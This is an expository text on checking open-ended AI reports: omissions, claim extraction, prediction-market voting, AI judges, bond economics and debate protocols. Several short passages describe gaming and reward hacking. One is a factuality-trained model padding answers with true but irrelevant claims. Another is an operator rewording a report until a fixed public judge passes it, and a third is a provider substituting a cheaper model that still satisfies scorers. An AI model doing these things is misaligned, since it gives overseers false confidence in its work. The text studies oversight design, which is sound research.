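The methods described so far let the cell maker confirm that a certain model wrote the battery report, but not that the report is right about coatings. If the cell maker tried to check that in the same way, by giving the question to two agents from different firms and calling in the engineer whenever their answers differed, it would have to call the engineer every time, because even two honest agents will give different answers.

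### What refereed delegation takes for granted

When two providers run the same deterministic program and their outputs differ, at least one of them has made an error. A question about coatings is open-ended, and as Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, such tasks have too many correct responses for anyone to list them all for comparison. One honest agent may write thirty pages organised by chemical mechanism and another may write twenty organised by cost, so the engineer can't tell from the difference whether either report is wrong.

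If the company ignored the wording and compared only the conclusions, it could find a real disagreement, but bisection couldn't find where it began. For example, one report might conclude that a coating solves most of the degradation problem and the other that it solves a small part. Bisection needs an agreed start and a fixed rule for every step, and the two reports share only a question. Halfway through, one covers electrolytes and the other factory costs, and no rule determines which sentence has to come next.

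Even if both sides write out their reasoning in a common format, they may agree on every study and still reach different conclusions. Suppose seven small trials, with 20 cells each, found that the coating works, and three large ones, with 200 cells each, found that it doesn't. The share of evidence favouring the coating is 70% if counted by trials and 19% if counted by cells. The dispute can't be narrowed any further than how to weight the trials, and the engineer has no instruction to execute that would settle it. Statisticians usually give larger trials more weight, but the small ones may have used cells more like the company's own.

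A referee who checks one step of a computation also knows exactly what she needs to see, because the instruction specifies the memory cells it uses. A sentence doesn't specify which other passages affect its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. Someone who checks the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" without that context may find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and wrongly call the claim false.

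Without these premises, an honest party is no longer guaranteed to win. A challenger can be right about the coating but have nothing small enough for the engineer to check.

### Faults with no location

Suppose the battery report contains this paragraph:

> A surface coating solves most of the degradation problem. In one study, coated cells kept 91% of their capacity after 1,000 charging cycles, while uncoated cells kept 80%. A second laboratory also found that coated cells lost less capacity. One manufacturer began coating its cathodes in 2024, and its warranty claims have halved. Coating adds about 3% to the cost of a cathode.

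Every sentence after the first is true, but both studies tested cells at 25 °C, and the company's cells run at 45 °C. In the largest trial so far, run at 45 °C, the coating cracked and coated cells aged as fast as uncoated ones. The report omits this trial. It also omits that the manufacturer's warranty claims halved in 2023 after it changed its electrolyte, before it had coated any cells.

The challenger can produce the missing trial, but the engineer then has to search thirty pages to confirm that it is missing and decide whether an honest writer would have included it. Every report leaves out almost everything known about its subject. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, such as missing background, comparisons and viewpoints. One type, the simplification of complex issues, was more common in real news than in misinformation. An omission is therefore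 not a fault in itself, though it can do a lot of damage. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) cites work that turned real news into misinformation by leaving things out a little at a time.

AI checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than additions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models scored 71 out of 100. Three of the models scored at least 86 at finding inserted lines, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average at finding removed ones. Newer models may do better at this task, but real omissions are harder to find because the checker has no complete original to compare against.

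Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a case closer to real use, in which an AI system listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and asked AI judges to score both against the transcript. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the clean one in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the flawed note left out a fact, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that judges do worse on missing facts because "an omission leaves no text to point at".

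Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions. A consultation is a favourable case because its transcript contains everything the note could have left out, whereas the battery report draws on a whole literature, which nobody can list in an hour.

If the report had mentioned the 45 °C trial in a footnote on page 27, it would not have omitted anything, but a reader of the coating section would still get the same false impression. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies a similar problem in news previews that lead readers to an interpretation the full article does not support. Human fact-checkers at PolitiFact, an American site, can rate such cases "Half True". *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reproduces the site's ratings, in which "Half True" means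 that a statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context, so someone has to decide which details are important.

The order of the sentences can mislead too. A reader told that a manufacturer coated its cathodes and that its warranty claims have halved will assume the coating helped. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this kind of error by rearranging the events in summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, Mike's violence comes before Amy leaves him and goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so Amy appears to have provoked the violence. FActScore, a method that checks each fact separately, scored 50.45 at telling accurate summaries from rearranged ones, where 50 is chance. The AI model behind FActScore scored 64 when it judged each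 summary as a whole.

Zheng and colleagues improved on the separate checks by also comparing the order of events with the source. This lets somebody dispute the order, but a text with 50 events has 1,225 pairs whose order could matter. Facts can also be related in other ways, such as by cause. *Beware of deception* (2023) quotes a political advertisement claiming that Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, "cut education to pay for" tax breaks. PolitiFact rated the claim half true and called the causal link between the cuts and the tax breaks murkier than the advertisement suggested.

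The word "most" is also open to dispute. Uncoated cells lose 20 percentage points of capacity in 1,000 cycles and coated cells lose 9, so the coating prevents 55% of the loss. The proposer can fairly call that most of the problem. But suppose the company needs cells that keep 80% of their capacity for 4,000 cycles. If coated cells keep ageing at the same rate, they last about 2,200 cycles instead of 1,000, which closes 41% of the gap, so the challenger can fairly say that most of the problem remains. Neither deserves to lose a bond, because both did the arithmetic correctly.

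A report can also quote its sources accurately and still be wrong. Suppose a later paper shows that the uncoated cells in the first study came from a faulty batch. The report's figures still match the study, so the proposer would win a dispute settled by looking up the record, even though the challenger is right about the chemistry. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact* to checking research reports only against their own citations, because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The parties could agree in advance to dispute only whether the report matches its source, which takes minutes to check, but finding out whether the claim is true may take a new experiment.

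Even a reference that experts wrote for the purpose can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The clinicians may have left some facts out deliberately, since a good clinical note is short, but a judge who treated their notes as the correct answer would penalise AI notes for being more complete.

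### Splitting a text into claims

The usual remedy is to split a text into small claims and check each one separately. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a biography into "atomic facts", each with a single piece of information, and reports the share that a source supports. SAFE, from 2024, extends the method to other subjects. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims that aren't relevant to the question and looks for evidence on the web. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify and reads neighbouring sentences for context. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check threw away too many verifiable claims, according to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

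Applied to the paragraph on coatings, the method gives a list like this:

| Claim | Can a dispute settle it? |
|---|---|
| In one study, coated cells kept 91% of their capacity after 1,000 cycles and uncoated cells 80% | Yes, from the study |
| A second laboratory found less capacity loss in coated cells | Yes, once the proposer names the laboratory |
| A manufacturer began coating its cathodes in 2024 | Yes, if the manufacturer published the change |
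| The manufacturer's warranty claims have halved | Only with access to its records and an agreed starting date |
| Coating adds about 3% to the cost of a cathode | Only after the parties agree on prices and on what "about" allows |
| A coating solves most of the degradation problem | No |

An extractor that keeps only verifiable claims would probably drop the last row, which the company cares about most. The other five claims are true, so the paragraph would get a perfect score. The list leaves out the temperature of the tests, the missing trial and the suggestion that the coating reduced warranty claims. An extractor could add that suggestion as a separate claim, but the proposer could reply that it isn't stated in the report.

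Extraction also loses information that is in the text. Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft Research, compared several methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable pieces of information in the sentences analysed. SAFE's covered 87%, but it also turned about three-quarters of the unverifiable pieces, such as opinions, into claims to check. Claimify, their own method, covered 88% of the verifiable pieces and explicitly included only 11% of the unverifiable ones. With every method, adding back missing context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight. But the added context can be wrong, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that such errors can make fact-checking worse.

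Splitting an answer into claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim about each state, but that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". VeriScore extracted about 7,400 claims from one set of answers, while another method extracted 27,700 from largely the same set. The effect of a penalty for each false claim, or of a limit on the share of false claims, would therefore depend heavily on the extraction method.

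Even a single extractor can give different lists of claims for the same text. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the responses. The score also depends on the evidence retrieved, since VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. For biographies, switching from web search to the person's Wikipedia article lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty percentage points and changed the ranking of the models.

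Two of the authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. That may be acceptable for screening a text for suspicious claims, but if a rejection cost the proposer its bond, about a third of the penalties would be wrong.

The money and time a check takes depend mostly on the kind of claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long response. VeriScore counts about 28 claims in a biography, which works out to roughly 14 cents per claim. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, and Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 data-centre GPUs.

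Claims in a research report can take far longer to check. Huang and colleagues say that verifying one can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds. At two hours each and $50 an hour, checking 200 claims would take 400 hours and cost $20,000, but the engineer has only one hour. A dispute would spare her most of that work, but the challengers would still have to do it.

### Writing what nobody can refute

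Penalties for false claims also give writers a reason to be vague. Suppose the proposer loses $100 for each refuted claim, 5% of its precise claims are honest mistakes, and challengers expose 80% of those mistakes. Each precise claim then costs the proposer $4 on average. "Capacity falls by two percentage points for every extra 10 °C" carries that risk, while "capacity tends to fall at higher temperatures" carries almost none. Unless the client pays at least $4 more for the precise version, the proposer does better to be vague. Raising the bond deters cheating in a computation, but here it strengthens the incentive to be vague.

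Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a language model with VeriScore as part of the reward. When asked to explain who Leon Wildes is, a model in their early experiments replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then recited correct facts about immigration law. When they later rewarded only the share of supported claims, that share rose from 45% to 70% on average across six sets of questions, but an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Rewarding the number of supported claims as well raised the share to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question.

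They then added a reward for answers that another AI model, acting as a judge, preferred to the original ones, without rewarding the number of claims. With this reward, 68% of the claims were supported, and the judge preferred the new answers 54% of the time. So the problem may be solvable, but this solution depends on a judge's opinion of the whole answer, which checking claims separately was supposed to avoid.

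Amatya and colleagues reran this method with a tenth of the original training and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the model's biographies. Most of the other models they tested included such claims at least as often, so the training may not have caused them. But answers with more of these claims received a higher reward, even with the relevance term included.

### Making a text easier to challenge

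The client can reduce vagueness by defining terms before the agent starts work. If "solves most of the degradation problem" is defined as "prevents at least half the capacity loss over 1,000 cycles at 45 °C", a measurement can settle the claim. Fox and colleagues found that written standards also help with judgements of importance. Two AI models that graded the importance of missing clinical details agreed barely more often than chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With a written rubric, the score was 0.66, although that test also used different models and more items.

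de Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, gives a mathematical version of this approach. A verifier who doesn't know the correct labels tests an evaluator who claims to know how to assign them. In each round, the evaluator has to produce a new item similar to the original, and the verifier checks it against an agreed rubric in one of two randomly chosen ways. According to de Wynter's proof, a lie survives *r* rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, which is 1.6% for three rounds. But the proof assumes that the answers to the rubric's questions, combined by some fixed rule, determine the correct label. The experiments used strings of zeros and ones, with questions such as whether a string has an even number of ones. A rubric for the coating section would have to specify how much a large trial counts against a small one, and agreeing on that would mean settling much of the dispute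 in advance.

Definitions also have to be specific enough that two people apply them the same way. Huyen mentions three tools that measure the "faithfulness" of an AI answer to its source, each with different instructions to the AI judge. One scores it from 1 to 5, another uses 0 or 1, and the third uses yes or no.

Requiring citations lets a checker find unsupported statements by looking up the cited records, but the writer still chooses what to cite, and a conclusion that draws on twenty papers may not appear in any of them. The client can also require the agent to state its search rule, such as "all trials of coated cells with at least 100 cells, published since 2020". A trial that fits the rule but is missing from the agent's list of included studies is then a witness, and the engineer can check the list without reading the report. The agent could still choose a rule that excludes an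 inconvenient trial, so the client should set or approve the rule before the search.

Structured output helps in a similar way. Instead of writing a paragraph, the agent fills in a form for each study with the temperature, the number of cells, the number of cycles and the result. If it leaves the temperature blank, anyone can see the gap. Fu and colleagues found that putting a marker wherever a line was missing improved the models' scores by 35.7% on average. But a form shows only the gaps that its designer thought of. The same limit applies to the method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which prepares a checklist of facts before it scores answers. If the checklist doesn't mention temperature, an answer isn't marked down for leaving it out.

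The rules can also let a challenger object that a passage is impossible to check, as Marro and colleagues' obscurity challenge does. This removes the advantage of vague writing, because the proposer can lose its bond for writing "capacity tends to fall at higher temperatures". But the referee has to decide how much vagueness is too much. The same problem arises when Claimify checks whether an ambiguous sentence has a clear meaning. Its test is whether a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation, which an engineer working alone can only guess.

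If she upholds every objection to a passage that lacks a firm reference, the agent will stop writing syntheses and recommendations, and the company will get a table of studies and have to draw its own conclusions. She could instead allow reasonable judgements to stand, but then she would have to decide which ones are reasonable, and an hour may not be enough for that.

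## What if a panel or a vote takes the place of the reference?

The company could put each disputed sentence in the battery report to a panel, and agree with the proposer beforehand to accept its verdict, instead of leaving the engineer to decide which judgements are reasonable. Prediction markets already settle disputes this way. People bet on questions written in plain English, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by June, and somebody has to decide what happened before anyone gets paid.

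### How the votes work

Polymarket, a leading prediction market, leaves most such decisions to UMA, a blockchain service whose token holders vote on the answer. UMA uses the usual bonds and challenge window. According to NexusFi, each side posts a $750 bond. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that the window lasts two hours to two days. A proposer whose answer stands also earns a small reward.

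If a dispute on UMA goes to a vote, token holders have 48 to 96 hours to decide it. They first publish a commitment that hides their vote and reveal the vote later, so nobody can copy it from the blockchain before then. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens, and UMA penalises those who vote with the minority.

Kleros, another voting scheme, draws a small jury for each case. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar system, describes how Kleros works. People deposit tokens to become eligible, and a larger deposit improves their chance of selection. The jurors vote in secret, and the answer with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for it receive the fees, along with the deposits of those who didn't. A losing party can appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen, and bribery becomes more expensive with each appeal.

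### Why voters give the expected answer

Neither scheme can pay voters for being right, because that would require the reference the vote is meant to replace. A flat fee doesn't help. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that a juror who gains nothing by reading the evidence does best to flip a coin.

Both schemes therefore pay for agreement with the majority. The idea comes from games in which strangers win a prize if they all make the same choice without talking. If they have to pick one of several squares and only one is black, most will pick the black one because they expect the others to do so. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point or Schelling point. The designers of Kleros assume that each juror expects the others to vote honestly, which makes the truth the focal point in a dispute.

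That works for obvious facts, but suppose a jury has to rule on whether a surface coating solves most of the degradation problem. One juror, a battery chemist, knows about the missing 45 °C trial and is certain that the claim is false. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the others, who have read only the report, will uphold it. If a juror gains $10 for siding with the majority and loses $10 otherwise, she loses $4 on average by voting against the claim and gains $4 by voting for it, however certain she is about the chemistry. She could try to persuade the others first, but if she fails, she can expect to earn more by voting with them.

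*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) reports that Kleros had settled more than a thousand disputes. But in 2020 *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract* found no study of Kleros's error rate, and called the claim that its jurors converge on the truth a conjecture.

UMA voters often converge on precedent. Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* says that proposers who follow the written rules exactly often lose disputes because of an unwritten custom, such as waiting until data are final. In July 2025 a trader submitted 40 answers about a NASCAR race one minute after Denny Hamlin crossed the line first. Hamlin did win, but UMA rejected the proposal as too early, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. At $750 a side, 40 disputes would put $60,000 in bonds at stake, six times the amount bet on the race.

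### The operating record

Few answers lead to a dispute. UMA put the share at 2% in spring 2025, and Kota gives about 1.5%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote, as reprinted in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. This figure is lower partly because a dispute can end without a vote if a second proposal goes unchallenged. But the number of disputes is rising. By May 2026 there had already been more than 1,150 that year, more than in all of 2025.

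UMA says that over 80% of disputes concern answers submitted too early, which leaves about 0.4% of all answers disputed on their substance and 99.6% not. UMA presents the 99.6% as the share of cases reaching a vote in which its voters agree, but the figure doesn't measure how far the voters agreed.

The share of proposals that are disputed also depends on who may make them. In September 2025 UMA began letting Polymarket restrict proposals to people with a good record. Incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

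Prediction markets largely avoid the verifier's dilemma, because anyone who would lose money from a false answer has a reason to challenge it. An answer's survival is therefore better evidence that it is true here than it would be for the battery report, at least in markets with a lot of money on both sides. By the rule for a perfect referee, a $750 bond can protect a market worth millions only if somebody checks practically every answer, and traders' own stakes give them a reason to do so.

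A full dispute takes four to six days, according to NexusFi, while staff at Kalshi, a rival market that settles its own questions, can decide in minutes. A bigger problem than the delay may be the influence of voters with a stake in the result. The Journal's analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. During one round in June 2026, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed that 17 of 332 voters held 93.8% of the votes committed by that point. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. One voter who bets on the disputes he votes on argued that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

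In March 2025 a holder of about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market, according to *Accord*. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* says the market asked whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States, and that voters settled it as "yes" without any evidence of a deal. Under a simple majority rule, a holder with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the remaining votes to win. Voters who expect that holder to win also have a financial reason to vote the same way. UMA raised the threshold to 65% the following month, so the same holder would now need 53% of the remaining votes. But any group with more than 35% of the votes can now block a decision and force another round.

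### Disputes over a word

In many contested cases the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what a word means. One market, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, drew more than $200 million in trading. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or that the pieces didn't match. The vote was "no", and according to Gensyn the argument for "no" was that a similar outfit had once counted as "not a suit".

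Another market, in April 2026, took bets on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the government of Lebanon. A trader from British Columbia had bet $567 that Hezbollah would never agree to a deal, and he read the rules as excluding this truce. Votes representing 87% of the tokens went against his reading, and he lost his money.

The question in a third market was "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" The company, now called Strategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Voters had to choose "yes" if the date of the sale counted or "no" if the date of the announcement did, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. Frances's *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* reports that Polymarket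 favoured "no", relying on a note it added to the market page after the conflict arose. The price of a "yes" share fell below one cent during the vote.

No witness could have settled these disputes, because both sides accepted the photographs, the truce and the company's filing. Gensyn argues that more precise wording is the remedy for ambiguity, but it's hard to predict which wording will cause trouble. Wen and colleagues gave AI models the rules of 549 markets that led to disputes and 549 that didn't. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports. The bitcoin question would probably have caused no trouble if Strategy had announced its sale on the same day.

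Polymarket is also reducing its reliance on a single voting scheme. It planned, from 2 November 2026, to let new markets use UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

### A fixed AI model as referee

An AI model could replace the voters, since it holds no tokens and has no bets on the outcome. In Gensyn's Judge, providers run a fixed, agreed model reproducibly, and Verde settles any disagreement about its verdict. Gensyn objects to judges that run on closed services such as GPT-5, because the company behind the service can change the model without notice and nobody can reproduce a verdict.

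This restores a firm reference, but for a different question. The parties now dispute what verdict this model gives on the text, not whether the text is right. Judge thus replaces a content claim with an execution claim, which Ortega, Decker and Boneville, writing for Gensyn, describe as "narrower but more useful". If the model misses the 45 °C trial and approves the paragraph on coatings, a challenger who knows about the trial still loses, because every honest re-run gives the same verdict.

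If the judge is public and fixed, the agent's operator could also run it privately and reword the report until it passes. Chan and colleagues raise a similar objection to Proof of Quality, a scheme in which small models score an answer and nobody checks how the provider produced it. A provider could substitute a cheaper model, as long as its answers satisfy the scorers.

Gensyn has since proposed to let an AI model give the first answer and allow token holders to overturn it only by a large majority. Suppose the model is wrong with probability *ε* and overturning it takes a share *α* of the votes. An attacker then needs *α* of the votes to impose a false answer when the model is right, but only a little more than 1 − *α* to block a correction when it is wrong. Gensyn multiplies the chance of each situation by how easy the attack is, and finds that the larger of the two results is smallest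 at *α* = 1 − *ε*. For a model that errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 95%, but anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can then protect a wrong answer. Gensyn also assumes that the question has a true answer, which it concedes is doubtful for a question like the one about the suit.

Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, combine a model with a human jury. Their example is a company that earns carbon credits for planting trees. A classifier compares satellite images of the land, and a cryptographic proof shows that the classifier ran correctly. If the owner thinks the classifier mistook a seasonal change for lost trees, a jury decides. Esposito et al. find that the system makes economic sense only if disputes are rare.

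### How reliable are AI judges?

In Wen and colleagues' study, the best of five AI models matched UMA's final answer in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets, using only information from before the decision. This measures agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. In the suit market, for example, a model that answered "not a suit" would be counted as right even if the outfit was a suit.

Kota gave three models the same search results for each of 1,189 questions that Kalshi's staff had settled. The best model got 82.4% right. Combining the three models' answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised this to only 83.4%. If three models as good as the best one had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority would have been right about 92% of the time. The actual models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69 (0 means unrelated and 1 means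 identical). Letting the models discuss their answers first lowered accuracy to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading correct ones.

The models were older or small, so current ones would probably score higher. Even so, when all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. On the rest, the panel's accuracy works out to about 71%. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people.

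*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested AI judges that choose the better of two answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. The paper also tested juries made by asking the same model several times. The errors in these repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, so more votes added almost nothing. By the paper's formula, three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 80.5% as a jury if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, compared with 90% if their errors are independent. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

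Access to the source can matter more than the choice of judge model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judge models to find unsupported claims, first without the source and then with it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge without the source scored well below the cheapest judge with it, despite costing at least ten times as much.

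For news summaries, the source improved precision, but adding a correct summary by someone else removed most of that gain. A second honest report on coatings would probably be no better as a reference.

### What an unreliable referee costs

With a perfect referee, a $99 bond and random checks on 1% of outputs are enough to deter a cheat who stands to gain $1. A referee who makes mistakes weakens the deterrent by letting some cheats go unpunished and by taking bonds from honest writers.

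Suppose challengers check a share *p* of outputs. When they check a false one, the referee convicts with probability *t*, and when they check a true one, the referee wrongly convicts with probability *u*. A cheat keeps the gain *g* unless convicted and otherwise loses the bond *S*, which comes to (1 − *pt*)*g* − *ptS* on average. An honest writer loses *puS* on average. Cheating therefore stops paying when

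(1 − *pt*)*g* < *p*(*t* − *u*)*S*, or equivalently *p* > *g* / (*tg* + (*t* − *u*)*S*).

With *g* = $1, *S* = $99, *t* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.2, the checking rate must exceed about 1.7%, a modest increase. At this rate, an honest writer loses about 33 cents per output, so the client has to pay at least that much extra to keep honest writers from leaving.

A larger bond doesn't solve the problem, because although challengers can check less often, each wrongful conviction costs more. As the bond grows, the honest writer's loss approaches *gu*/(*t* − *u*), which here is a third of what a cheat could gain. If a false output could win a $10,000 bet, honest writers would lose about $3,300 per output.

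A referee with *t* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.2 has a balanced accuracy of 0.8, slightly better than the best judge in Kumar and colleagues' test. A judge without the source, with a balanced accuracy of 0.575, might have *t* = 0.575 and *u* = 0.425. With that judge as referee, challengers would have to check about 6.5% of outputs, and an honest writer would lose $2.73 per output to deter a fraud worth $1. Replacing the first referee with a jury of three equally accurate judges would cut the honest writer's loss from 33 cents to 13 cents if their errors were independent, but only to 32 cents if the errors had a correlation of 0.7.

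These figures assume that the referee convicts false outputs more often than true ones. Careful engineers can disagree on whether a coating solves "most" of a problem, so a referee may take the bonds of honest and dishonest writers about equally often. If *t* and *u* are equal, the right-hand side of the first inequality is zero, and cheating pays whatever the checking rate or bond.

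## Can debate reduce a large human judgement to one small question?

In a debate, two AI systems narrow the disputed claim by arguing, and a human referee rules only on the final point, whereas a panel or an AI judge has to rule on the whole claim. The method works like bisection of a program, except that the last step can be a question only a person can answer.

Suppose the cell maker gives the battery agent a written procedure for the section on coatings. The agent must find every trial with at least 100 cells, leave out those with a clear flaw in their method, and report whether most of the remaining trials favour the coating. A program could do the searching and counting, but deciding whether a trial has a clear flaw takes human judgement. Theorists model such judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters predict the oracle's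 answers from what they have learned about people. The referee gets the real answers by asking a person, and the aim is to ask very few questions.

### How much work the honest side has to do

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that a referee limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between players with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

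Debate can reduce a large human judgement to one small question through bisection, which repeatedly halves the part in dispute. A machine with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, before it repeats a state, yet after 100 rounds of halving the referee has only one step to check. The messages are short, but an honest debater may have to run half the computation to know the true halfway state, which would take about 20,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

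Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side does little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task of *T* steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*. The number of questions a person must answer stays constant however long the task is.

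The paper's most general protocol uses *cross-examination*. The proposer writes out every step of its work, the challenger names one step it considers wrong, and the referee checks only that step. Each debater can also question a fresh copy of the other that hasn't seen the debate, which makes it harder to keep up a false story. The motivating example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody wants to pay an expert to read every draft a model produces in training. After training, the two models would still debate, but without a person, and the user would trust the proposer's output unless the challenger pointed out a flaw.

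People often disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the 2023 paper also covers an oracle that gives each answer with some probability. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and states a 75% chance that a person would call that study's method flawed. If the challenger objects, the referee puts the question to a group of raters, and the proposer wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree. With 100 raters, the observed share would typically be within about four percentage points of the true share. This settles whether the proposer predicted people's opinion correctly. In the theory, that opinion is the correct answer, so a flaw that most raters overlook doesn't count.

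The number of raters needed depends on how sensitive the final result is to their answers. If a shift of one percentage point in every answer can move the probability of the final result by at most *K* points, the referee needs a number of answers proportional to *K*². When the result is sensitive to every step of the procedure, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the method then saves nothing. When *K* is 1, the number of answers is constant but still large, because the protocol as published calls for about 20 million to settle one dispute. A practical version could presumably use far fewer.

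Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. The theorems don't apply if an AI system reaches a correct conclusion but can't write out its reasoning in steps a person could follow.

### Why the referee needs only log₂(*s*) + 3 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how many bits the referee has to read. The setting is a fixed yes-or-no question about some input bits and a circuit, known to everyone, that answers it. The circuit has *s* gates, each applying a simple operation, such as AND or OR, to two earlier values. Suppose the proposer claims that the answer is 0, meaning "no".

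1. The proposer writes down a value for every gate.
2. The challenger names one gate. It can choose a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the final gate if the proposer gave it the value 1.
3. The referee reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(*s*) bits. She then reads the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more.
4. She rules for the challenger if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the final one and its value is 1. Otherwise, she rules for the proposer.

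If the true answer is 0, an honest proposer writes down the true value of every gate. Each value follows from its inputs and the final one is 0, so the challenger has no error to name and loses.

If the true answer is 1, the proposer must defend a false claim. If it lists the final gate's value as 1, the challenger names that gate and wins. If it lists the value as 0, at least one value on the list is false. The first gate with a false value, in the order the circuit computes them, has correct inputs, because each input is either an input bit or the value of an earlier gate. A false value can't follow from correct inputs, so the challenger names this gate and wins. The honest side therefore always wins, and the referee reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

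A small circuit shows why a lie has nowhere to hide. Three reviewers vote 1, 0 and 1 on whether a trial is sound, and the circuit computes the majority:

| Gate | Operation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first vote AND second vote | 0 |
| 2 | first vote OR second vote | 1 |
| 3 | gate 2 AND third vote | 1 |
| 4 (final) | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 |

A proposer who claims that the majority voted "no" must write 0 for gate 4, which contradicts the 1 at gate 3. It can change gate 3 to 0, but that contradicts gate 2 and the third vote. If it also changes gate 2, that contradicts the first vote, which it can't change.

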